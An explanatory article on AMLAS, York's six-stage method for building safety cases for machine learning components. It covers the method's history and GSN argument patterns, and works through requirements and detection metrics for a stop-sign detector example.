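# AMLAS: building a safety case for a machine learning component

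## What AMLAS is and where it came from

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a process for building the case that a machine learning component, such as a pedestrian detector in a car, is safe to use in a particular system. Researchers at the University of York, in England, published it in February 2021 as free guidance for safety engineers and machine learning developers. In each of its six stages, the engineers produce evidence and a written argument that the evidence supports the safety case.

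The need for such a process comes from how people build trained software. Engineers who write the control program for a railway signal begin with a detailed specification and can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can write a comparable specification for recognising a stop sign, because it would have to list which arrangements of pixels amount to a stop sign at dusk, in rain or behind a branch. Developers instead collect labelled pictures and let a training algorithm find the patterns in them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing the detailed specification with representative data sets. Anything missing from the pictures is then missing from the specification, and no one will find the omission by reading the code. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection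 at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) adds that the usual measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a program do not apply to neural networks.

### Hazards, safety cases and models

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are states of a system that could lead to harm. If a self-driving car's camera software fails to detect a stop sign, that is a failure of one component. The hazard is the car entering the junction at speed, and the harm is a collision. Whether the failure leads to the hazard depends on the rest of the system, since a map that records the sign or an attentive driver might make up for the miss.

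A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it after their own disasters. A regulator sets the goal, and the developer chooses how to meet it and justifies that choice. This suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it.

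Habli and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases lack robust evidence of effectiveness, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible on their face. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which drew attention to the danger of safety cases turning into paperwork. AMLAS can make the safety case for a trained model more complete, but it cannot show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

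AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning. Developers start from a training set *T* of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an input such as a camera image and each *y* is its label, usually supplied by a person. They assume that some unknown function *f* links the two, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and they look for a function *h* that approximates *f*. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters of *h* to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the correct ones. Because *f* is unknown, the labels serve as the correct outputs, and a wrong label trains *h* towards a wrong output. A low loss on *T* is also weak evidence of safety. A single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values, so the training set can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs the camera will capture. The important measure is generalisation, which is how well *h*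 performs on inputs that were not in *T*.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) begins by distinguishing the ML model, which is the trained function *h*, from the ML component, which is that model running on its hardware and software. The distinction matters in practice because a model that passes every test on a developer's workstation may do worse after engineers compress it to fit the small computer in a car.

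### The six stages

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system, its operating environment and the component's role, and decide which safety requirements the component has to meet, stating these allocated safety requirements without reference to machine learning.
2. **Requirements.** They translate each allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which someone can measure on the model and which cover at least its performance (how well it scores on a stated measure) and its robustness (how well it holds up when inputs differ from the training data).
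3. **Data management.** They specify, gather and check three data sets: development data to build the model, internal test data for the developers' own tests, and verification data that the developers do not see.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, test them, and record what they tried and why.
5. **Model verification.** Using the verification data, mathematical proof or both, a team checks whether the model meets its ML safety requirements on inputs that played no part in training.
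6. **Model deployment.** Engineers install the model in the real system and check that the component still meets its allocated safety requirements there.

The work produces artefacts, which may be documents, data sets, models or results. Each has an identifying letter; the ML safety requirements, for example, are artefact [H]. At the end of each stage, the team fits that stage's artefacts into an argument pattern, which is a reusable argument with placeholders for the details of one system. The completed arguments together form the safety case for the component.

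All this happens alongside development, while the engineers can still change their choices easily, and they return to an earlier stage when a check fails. If verification shows that the stop-sign detector misses too many signs in thick fog, the team may return to Stage 3 to collect foggy pictures, or to Stage 4 to train the model differently. Hawkins and colleagues also allow the team to reconsider the ML safety requirement itself, which should make a reviewer wary. A team that relaxes a requirement because its model failed has to show that the weaker version still satisfies the allocated safety requirement it was derived from.

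### How York developed it

AMLAS grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, set up the programme with the University of York. The university announced it in 2017 as a £12 million programme led by John McDermid, a specialist in the safety of systems and software. A 2016 review for the Foundation had identified assurance and regulation, particularly of safety, as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems.

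The programme's first contribution to the method was a survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). It divided the life of a trained model into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and set out the properties that the products of each stage should have. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The survey then reviewed the methods available for achieving each property and noted the open problems. Rob Ashmore worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, and was a visiting fellow of the York programme. Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson went on to co-write AMLAS, which keeps the survey's four stages, under the same names, as Stages 3 to 6. The survey took the model's requirements as given, although a data set can be balanced and complete for the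 wrong task. Because its purpose was to collect methods, it also did not explain how to combine their results into an argument.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues supplied the argument in 2020, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The main claim in their pattern is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in a defined operating context, which is narrower than a claim that the model performs well and more useful to a safety engineer. Around this claim they placed six assurance claim points, which mark where a separate argument must show why something, such as the test data, deserves trust. Because patterns alone do not tell anyone what evidence to produce or how, they added a process made up of the survey's four stages, preceded by a stage for eliciting requirements. Development and assurance ran in parallel in this process,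 preferably done by different people. The assurance team would gather its own data set, look for rare and difficult cases to include, and keep the data from the developers until they had delivered a final model. The verification data in AMLAS are based on this idea.

Later that year, Gauerhof and colleagues, from the engineering company Bosch and from York, ran a trial on a realistic task. They started with a requirement for the whole car, that it shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derived requirements for the detector from it. The detector would have to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, miss any one of them in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The 50-metre distance assumes a car that travels at 60 kilometres an hour and slows by 20 kilometres an hour each second. Steady braking at that rate takes about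 25 metres, so the figure contains a margin that the paper does not explain.

They derived requirements for the data from these requirements, then checked JAAD, a public set of driving videos, and found that it did not meet many of them. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and lacked some British types of crossing. They showed no fog and nobody running, and most of the pedestrians were much closer to the car than 50 metres. The model the team trained on these videos had a log-average miss rate (the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates) of 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall in the image. The rate was 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. People look small when they are far away, which is where the car most needs to detect them.

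The study covered only the data and training, and it did not produce a detector that could be called safe. It did reveal gaps that a single accuracy score would have hidden. It also exposed a weakness in the data requirements, several of which specify a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians or distances without defining how much is sufficient. Five years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective as an open question.

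The 2021 guidance turned these pieces into a full method. Its six authors were Richard Hawkins, Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. They put a scoping stage first, so that the argument begins with the hazards of the whole system, and divided the six stages into 17 activities. They also reused the pedestrian crossing as a running example, including the 50-metre figure. The word "shall" marks what users of the guidance must do, while notes and examples explain it. The University of York announced the guidance on 4 February in *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), and reported that experts from industry and academia had reviewed the process since it was first presented at a workshop in New York a year earlier. Evaluation through case studies was still to come.

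The AMLAS guidance is dated February 2021 and labelled version 1. The University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page now gives 2022 as the launch year, perhaps because York promoted the method to a wider public in March 2022 with the press release *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (2022). In May 2022, the university's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the manual for an add-in to the drawing program Microsoft Visio, referred to version 1.1, and there seems to be no higher version number in use. York's *Download AMLAS* page offers a single PDF and does not state its version.

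The programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which launched in May 2024 and now distributes AMLAS. The Centre is again a partnership between the Foundation and the university. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028.

The six people who wrote the guidance published a revised account in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 2025. The guidance took its examples from several fields, including cancer screening and driving, while the 2025 paper follows one example, a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car, through all six stages. The paper also revises the deployment stage and reports on early applications. Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS as the first method, independent of any one industry, that covers the whole lifecycle and explains how to build a safety case from it. Earlier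 researchers had proposed templates for the argument, but the York team judged that these gave too little guidance on connecting the argument to development work.

### What falls within its scope

AMLAS focuses mainly on offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the system goes into service. Hawkins and colleagues chose it because it was the main use of machine learning in autonomous systems, and suggested that other kinds, such as reinforcement learning, might still benefit from the stages on requirements and data. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, found that AMLAS cannot be applied directly to this kind of learning. The agent generates its experience by acting, often in a simulator, so there is no fixed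 collection of labelled examples to specify and check. Their adaptation, AMLAS-RL, replaces AMLAS's three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.

Generative models are outside the main scope too. Paterson and colleagues state in a footnote that they are concerned with traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than with large language models. AMLAS would be awkward to apply to a general-purpose model anyway, because Stage 1 needs a component with a defined role in a defined system, and developers usually build general-purpose models before anyone has decided where they will be used.

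AMLAS addresses safety and covers other qualities, such as a model's energy consumption, only if they affect the safe operation of the system. Better average accuracy doesn't necessarily make a system safer, because a detector with a higher overall score may still miss more of the signs at fast junctions.

AMLAS covers the machine learning component, not the whole system. The system's safety requirements come from a separate hazard analysis, and the argument for the component rests on the explicit assumption that those requirements are correct. If the analysts missed a hazard, a team could complete all six stages correctly and still deploy a dangerous component. Hawkins and colleagues therefore say that the safety case for the overall system must support this assumption, and they warn against using AMLAS without other standards.

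York has its own guidance for that larger task, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), an eight-stage process that starts from the system's operating context. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) places AMLAS within SACE's design stage, so that the component's safety case becomes part of the system's. Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument joins SACE and AMLAS to an argument about ethics and has a separate branch for general-purpose AI models.

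## How the argument patterns work and fit together

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing an argument as labelled shapes joined by arrows. Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Its rules appear in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which users of the notation from industry and universities wrote together. The broadest claim goes at the top of the drawing, narrower claims go below it, and the evidence goes at the bottom. GSN has six basic elements:

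| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a sentence that is either true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short account of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the argument relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported |
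| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy |

A solid-headed arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs to a context, assumption or justification. An author who places two goals under a third is asserting that if both are true, the third is true. The arrows must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath them, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

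A pattern is a GSN diagram with gaps. Curly brackets and a small triangle mark text that engineers must replace with details of their own system, a step called instantiating the pattern. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument not yet developed. A solid ball on an arrow marks multiplicity, meaning engineers repeat the part below it, for example once for each requirement. A solid diamond marks a choice between kinds of support. In the AMLAS verification pattern, a team can choose testing, mathematical proof or both. A finished safety case should normally contain none of these marks.

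### The scoping argument for a stop-sign detector

The scoping pattern is the smallest of the six, and it contains the claim that the other five support. This top goal, G1.1, reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as their example, the engineers replace the bracketed words with "The object detection component". The claim means little until someone says which requirements and which environment, so four contexts point to the documents that do:

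- C1.1 refers to the operating environment description, artefact [B]. For the detector, this would cover British roads and the rain, fog and light that the car will meet on them.
- C1.2 refers to the description of the system and its architecture, [C]. The camera supplies the detector, whose results pass through a database of objects to the software that decides when to brake. In the finished drawing, this box may contain only the words "System and architecture report 2.04".
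- C1.3 refers to the description of the component, [D], which takes in video frames and returns a box and a label for each object it finds.
- C1.4 refers to the allocated safety requirements, [E]. One of them is that the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

AMLAS relies on a separate hazard analysis, so assumption A1.1 is that the system safety process has identified the requirements allocated to the component. Because a GSN assumption applies to everything beneath it, all the other patterns depend on A1.1. If the analysts chose 80 metres for a car that needs 100 metres to stop on a wet hill, no claim in those patterns would expose the mistake.

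The contexts need scrutiny too. In their 2020 pattern, Picardi and colleagues attached an assurance claim point to the operating environment description, so the team had to argue separately that the description was adequate. Paterson and colleagues accept that such arguments may be appropriate in the scoping pattern but leave them out to keep the drawing clear. Without these arguments, an important omission from the description is easier to overlook. If the description leaves out road workers' handheld stop signs, no later stage will require pictures of them, and the verification team will have no reason to test for them.

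Strategy S1.1 supports the top claim by splitting the argument into development and deployment. The split is useful because developers cannot check every allocated requirement on the model alone. For example, how quickly the detector processes a frame depends on the computer in the car, so Hawkins and colleagues leave such requirements to tests of the installed component. The top claim is supported only if both branches hold.

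### How the six patterns join

The main claims fit together as follows:

- Scoping pattern, G1.1: the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements.
  - Requirements pattern, G2.1: the development of the model satisfies the allocated safety requirements.
    - G2.3: the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones.
    - G2.2: the model satisfies the ML safety requirements.
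      - Verification pattern, G5.1: the model satisfies one particular ML safety requirement.
      - Data pattern, G3.1, joined at an assurance claim point: the data are sufficient.
      - Learning pattern, G4.1, joined at an assurance claim point: the development of the model is sufficient.
  - Deployment pattern, G6.1: the deployed component satisfies the allocated safety requirements.

The requirements pattern has two claims under G2.1 because a model could meet all its ML safety requirements and still be unsafe if those requirements poorly translated the allocated ones. The argument under G2.2 divides into performance and robustness. Each ML safety requirement has its own copy of the verification argument. The stop-sign example has one performance requirement and one robustness requirement, so its safety case needs two copies.

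The data and learning patterns connect to the main argument through the contexts of G2.2, which name the model and the data. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square, links each of these contexts to a supporting argument. The device comes from a 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They complained that safety cases had become long and rambling because engineers included anything that might be relevant to safety. They proposed limiting the safety argument to claims about the system and its hazards, and putting the reasons for trusting those claims in a separate confidence argument.

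A test report showing that the detector finds enough stop signs is direct evidence of how the detector behaves. The data argument helps a reviewer judge how far to trust that report. Suppose the people labelling the verification pictures overlooked every sign half hidden by a hedge. Each time the detector missed one of those signs, the test would count the miss as a correct result, and the score would be too high. Good data cannot show on their own that the detector works, because developers can still train a poor detector on a balanced and carefully labelled set of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues say that good data make it possible for a model to meet its requirements but cannot guarantee it.

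The learning argument draws on a log of how the developers trained and chose the model. A reviewer can use the log to check, for instance, whether a good score came after many attempts at the same test.

This separation suits conventional software better than machine learning, because untidy records do not make a program fail, whereas too few foggy pictures in the training data can make a detector miss signs in fog. Flawed data can therefore cause the hazard as well as give reason to doubt the evidence. The AMLAS arrangement still works as long as the verification tests would expose the resulting failures. For conditions that the tests barely cover, such as a damaged sign in heavy rain at dusk, the safety case relies on the data argument much more than that argument's place at the side of the diagram suggests.

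### Artefacts and the AMLAS tool

The lettered artefacts link the argument diagrams to the engineering work. In Activity 1, engineers write the allocated safety requirements, [E], which are referenced in context C1.4. In Activity 3, they translate [E] into the ML safety requirements, [H], which they then use to specify the data, test candidate models and verify the chosen one. The verification results are [Z], which appears as a solution in the verification argument. A reviewer who doubts a claim can follow the letters back to the document behind it, and a team that changes [H] can find every claim and activity the change affects.

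The 36 artefacts in the 2025 paper run from [A] to [JJ]. Six are the blank patterns and six are the completed arguments. The letters in the deployment stage differ between versions. [HH] is the completed deployment argument in the 2021 guidance but the integration test results in the 2025 paper. Comparing two AMLAS safety cases therefore requires knowing which version each team followed.

The University of York's free Visio add-in, announced in *AAIP launches AMLAS tool to support use of leading methodology* (2022), helps with this cross-referencing. According to the university's manual, an engineer opens an artefact and either links a file to it or edits its description. The curly brackets then disappear, the border turns dark green, and the artefact shows as instantiated wherever an argument refers to it. If the engineer enters two performance requirements and three robustness requirements,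 the tool draws five verification arguments. Progress bars show how much work is complete.

The University of York describes the tool as a prototype. Its first version gives users little freedom to change York's arguments, even if their system needs an extra claim. Its progress bars depend on whether artefacts have content, regardless of quality, so linking an empty file would be enough to move them.

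### Complete arguments with weak evidence

The patterns have the same weakness. Suppose a team verifies the stop-sign detector on 40 frames, all from dry summer days, and the detector finds the sign in every frame. The team can cite the results as [Z], write a short justification of its test data as [AA], and remove the last curly brackets. The verification pattern includes a claim that the test data are sufficient, so a careful reviewer would know where to object. But neither AMLAS nor GSN has a general rule for how many frames are enough or how varied they must be. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

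*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, assurance work done after the fact, and safety cases produced only as paperwork. Richard Hawkins, who was also first author on the 2021 guidance, argues that improving the process will help more than inventing new notations or tools, and wants engineers to look for ways the system may be unsafe. This is a fair criticism of relying on patterns, since starting from a template of favourable claims can lead a team to search for favourable evidence.

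Assurance claim points are one way to deal with weak evidence. In the 2011 scheme, the confidence argument at each point must give grounds for believing an assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and justify accepting them. A gap may be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would be little affected if the assertion were wrong. In an example about an insulin pump, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues considered whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They could accept this doubt because no such faults had been reported and testing the finished pump would reveal a mismatch with the design.

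If a gap is too serious to accept, the engineers can change the system, restrict its use, add an independent source of evidence to the argument or strengthen the existing evidence. For example, a team with few pictures of stop signs in snow could add a map that records the signs, prevent the car from driving itself in snow, cite trials on a test track or collect more pictures. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues say the effort should reflect the risk, but someone still has to judge when to stop.

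AMLAS adopts only part of this scheme. Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to state the uncertainties in their data and their model, but the data and learning patterns include no claim that the team has listed the remaining gaps and shown them to be acceptable. A team can therefore complete both patterns without drawing attention to what it does not know.

Another remedy is to include objections in the argument. Safety engineers call these defeaters, because each would defeat a claim if it were right. Version 3 of the GSN standard, published three months after the AMLAS guidance, added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything that a challenge defeats. Engineers can challenge evidence, a claim or the link between them. In the example of the 40 summer frames, the challenge belongs on the link, because the test report is accurate but isn't sufficient support for a claim about all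 weather. The team could answer by testing in rain and fog, or by showing that the operating environment description excludes those conditions.

Robin Bloomfield and colleagues took a similar approach in 2021 in a set of templates for autonomous systems, which include general forms for defeaters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as covering requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors that use machine learning. These are among the earlier templates that the York team set out to improve on. AMLAS could still borrow their defeaters, since its patterns have no place for a challenge, even in the 2025 version. Defeaters would make it harder to fill in a pattern without thinking, but they capture only the objections that someone raises, and a team reviewing its own work might choose easy ones.

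Lee and colleagues offer templates that include quality criteria for evidence, and they envisage government bodies or accredited third parties checking whether a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. AMLAS would benefit from outside reviewers because they have less reason to accept a convenient justification. Lee and colleagues focus mainly on generative and other advanced AI systems, for which they find existing patterns inadequate. One difficulty they raise would also affect AMLAS. If an outside supplier can update a model without notice, the contexts in the safety case may describe a model that is no longer in use. A carmaker that controls its own stop-sign detector can avoid this by treating each update as a new deployment.

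A calculation can also show when there is too little evidence. If a detector misses the sign in a proportion *p* of frames, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses 5% of frames, the most that the allocated requirement permits, would miss none in 40 frames about 13% of the time. A slightly worse detector would pass almost as often, so a perfect score on 40 frames is weak evidence that the requirement is met. The 13% chance falls below 5% only when the test is extended to 59 frames. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because neighbouring video frames look alike and are not independent. Verification teams also deliberately choose difficult cases, so their results do not directly give the miss rate on ordinary roads.

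Combining confidence across a whole argument is harder, because the result depends on how the doubts are related, and that is a matter of judgement. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 60% confident that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰). In the worst case, where no two claims can be false together, the figure falls to 50%. If all the doubts come down to a single one, such as whether the labels are reliable, it stays at 95%. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence in a safety case cannot be reduced to a single attribute. A reviewer who receives only a final percentage cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the labels, the test conditions or the requirements, which would each need different work.

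## Stages 1 and 2: from system hazards to requirements on the model

In the first two stages of AMLAS, engineers turn a hazard at the level of the whole car, such as entering a junction without stopping, into numerical targets that they can test a trained model against. In the later stages, they work towards those targets.

### Allocating requirements to the component

Activity 1 starts from four documents: the system safety requirements [A] and the descriptions of the operating environment [B], the system [C] and the component [D]. The hazard analysis behind [A] has to identify which component failures could contribute to each hazard. A stop-sign detector could miss a sign, report one that isn't there, or get a real sign's location wrong. The engineers decide how much the detector must do to prevent each hazard, and record the result as the allocated safety requirements [E]. In Activity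 2 they fit these documents into the scoping pattern.

Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to take account of redundancy, since a second source of the same information can make the requirements on the trained component less strict. Suppose the car may miss no more than one stop sign in 10,000, and its digital map lacks one sign in 100. If the map and the detector fail independently, the detector may miss one sign in 100. Independence is doubtful, though, because a temporary sign at roadworks is probably missing from the map and may also be unusual enough for the detector to miss.

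Human review can also justify a less strict requirement on the model. For example, a clinician who reviews every result from a cancer screening system may catch its mistakes. But Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clinician who accepts nearly every result adds little protection, so the engineers need evidence of how people behave with the system before they relax the requirement.

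Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing this decision on the performance of an existing system, on safety standards, or on input from experts and users who know the setting. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues propose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

### Three requirements for the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues describe how engineers would get from that comparison to a requirement. They would set a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and use the number of signs the car meets over that distance to find the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so they would then work out how many of those frames the decision software needs. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how far away detection has to begin. The result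 is three allocated requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability that the detector reports a stop sign on the planned route where none exists shall be below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

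SR1 addresses collisions at junctions. SR2 addresses needless stops, which can cause rear-end collisions, and SR3 addresses signs that apply to a different road, such as a sign at the end of a motorway exit.

The paper gives none of the intermediate figures, so a reviewer cannot check whether 95% or 80 metres is right. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling below about 49 miles an hour. On a British country road with a limit of 60, the car would have to brake 50% harder to stop in that distance, even if it reacted instantly.

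SR1 also leaves unclear whether its 95% figure applies to each sign separately or to the pooled frames from all signs. At 30 miles an hour and 30 frames a second, the camera records about 180 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. If the figure applies to each sign, SR1 allows nine misses in those frames, which would hardly matter if they were scattered. But if the team pools the frames, a detector that never detects one sign in 20 and always detects the others also scores 95%. The phrase "any stop sign" suggests that the figure applies to each sign, and the team should state that explicitly.

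At 30 frames a second, the 1% rate that SR2 allows means a false sign about every 3.3 seconds. Braking for each one would itself be a hazard, so SR2 is safe only if the software between the detector and the brakes discards brief detections. Suppose that software acts only when a sign appears in at least six of 12 consecutive frames. If false detections were independent, they would trigger it in only about one in a billion groups of 12 frames.

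However, real errors often persist from frame to frame. The 1% limit allows 1,080 false frames in an hour. These could be isolated errors, which the filter would remove, or they could come from six advertising boards that the detector mistakes for stop signs for six seconds each, which the filter would not remove. SR2 does not distinguish between these cases. The filter therefore belongs in the system description [C], and the safety case for the whole car has to show that it works.

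A study of a similar detector supplies the missing arithmetic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so a failed warning counts as minor, and the system may fail about once in 1,000 flight hours. The detector's share is no more than two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The component looks at 12 frames and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six, so it fails when it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each frame independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is

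P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

This reaches two in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds *p* down to 0.1, which gives about five failures in 100,000, and so requires the model to detect the sign in at least 90% of frames.

Here a reader can follow every step from the hazard to the 90%, but the derivation treats consecutive frames as independent, which they are not. A detector that misses every frame of one sign in ten also scores 90%, yet it fails 500 times as often as the objective allows. Pai accepts that the frames are not independent and argues that the assumption may be used to set the requirement but not to verify it. That is defensible only because Pai also keeps the requirement on whole sequences of frames, which a team would also have to test, whereas SR1 has no accompanying requirement on sequences.

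### From intention to specification

In Activity 3 the team translates the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements, artefact [H]. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they use to build and check it. For example, a driver knows without written rules to ignore a stop sign printed on an advertisement and to obey one half covered in ivy. When a detector takes over that part of the task, someone has to write this knowledge as requirements or represent it in the data.

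Hawkins and colleagues object to letting the data define the rules, because the events that matter most for safety are rare in the pictures. The labels are also less definite than they look. Shahbeigi and Hawkins's survey of research on such requirements, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025), cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. If people's idea of a category shifts like this, a model trained on their labels learns a less precise version of it.

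One answer in the survey is partial specification, in which the team writes down the properties it can state and monitors the system in operation to cover the rest. For a stop sign, it might specify the shape, colour and lettering, how much of the sign may be hidden, and that a printed picture of a sign does not count. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour this approach but acknowledge that it is hard to say how much specification is enough. They also find that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped develop, sets out what a team must demonstrate but gives no detailed methods for writing the requirements.

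Under AMLAS, the requirements in [H] must cover performance and robustness, and they must concern the outputs that the hazard analysis identified as relevant to safety. A general accuracy score would not be enough, because some errors have worse consequences than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70.

The team also has to analyse how the model's outputs can go wrong and report new failures to the people responsible for the hazard analysis. For example, the detector might mark reflections of stop signs in shop windows, a cause of false stops that the original analysts may not have considered. The team may then have to add a requirement to prevent this error.

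### Measuring an object detector

The stop-sign detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score. Testers compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real signs. They measure how well two boxes match using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If the detector draws a box of the right size, 40 pixels square, but 10 pixels too far to the left, the two boxes share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

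Testers choose an IoU threshold, often 0.5. A predicted box that exceeds it is a true positive (TP). A predicted box with no matching sign is a false positive (FP), and a sign with no matching box is a false negative (FN). Two measures follow:

- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's reports that are correct.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real signs that the detector finds.

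Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the minimum confidence score a box needs to count as a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more signs but usually makes more false reports. Average precision summarises this trade-off. Testers vary the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 1. Mean average precision is the average of these areas over all object classes, so for stop signs alone it equals average precision.

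Detectors with the same average precision can behave very differently. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe three imaginary detectors that each have an average precision of exactly 0.5. The first finds half the objects and makes no false reports. The second finds every object but draws an unwanted second box for each. The third falls between them, with precision declining as recall rises. A car using the first detector would miss half the stop signs that a car using the second would find.

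The measure also reflects little of how accurately the boxes are placed. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) point out in *One Metric to Measure them All* that a box barely passing the IoU threshold counts as much as a perfect one.

### Does MLR1 imply the allocated requirements?

Paterson and colleagues replace SR1, SR2 and SR3 with a single performance requirement, MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign. They reason that this measure combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes, which correspond to the three allocated requirements. But a detector can satisfy MLR1 and still violate any of those three requirements.

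**SR1.** A detector can pass MLR1 without reaching the 95% recall that SR1 requires. For example, a detector might find 90% of the signs with no false reports but miss the other 10% at every confidence threshold. Its precision-recall curve would stay at a precision of 1 until recall reached 0.90 and then stop, so the area under it would be 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, which is enough to pass MLR1. Because precision cannot exceed 1, the area can never be larger than the detector's highest recall, so MLR1 guarantees only that recall reaches 90% at some threshold. Raising the required area to 0.95 would exclude this detector, but the car might still run a passing detector at a threshold where its recall is below 95%. MLR1 also does not mention the 80 metres, so good results on large, nearby signs could make up for poor results on distant ones.

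**SR2.** A detector with an average precision of 0.90 can still far exceed SR2's limit on false signs. Suppose 5,000 frames contain one stop sign each and 5,000 contain none. The detector can find every sign, nine in ten of its reports are correct at every threshold, and each false report falls in a different empty frame, which gives it an average precision of 0.90. At the threshold where it finds 95% of the signs, it makes 4,750 correct reports and about 528 false ones, so it reports a sign in more than 10% of the empty frames, over ten times the limit in SR2. To get below 1%, the team would have to raise the threshold until the detector found only about 9% of the signs.

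Precision also depends on the share of pictures that contain a stop sign. On a real road most frames contain none, so the detector has more chances to report a false sign for every real one it could find. A detector that behaves the same way in both settings would therefore have lower precision on the road than on a test set full of signs. MLR1 does not specify this share.

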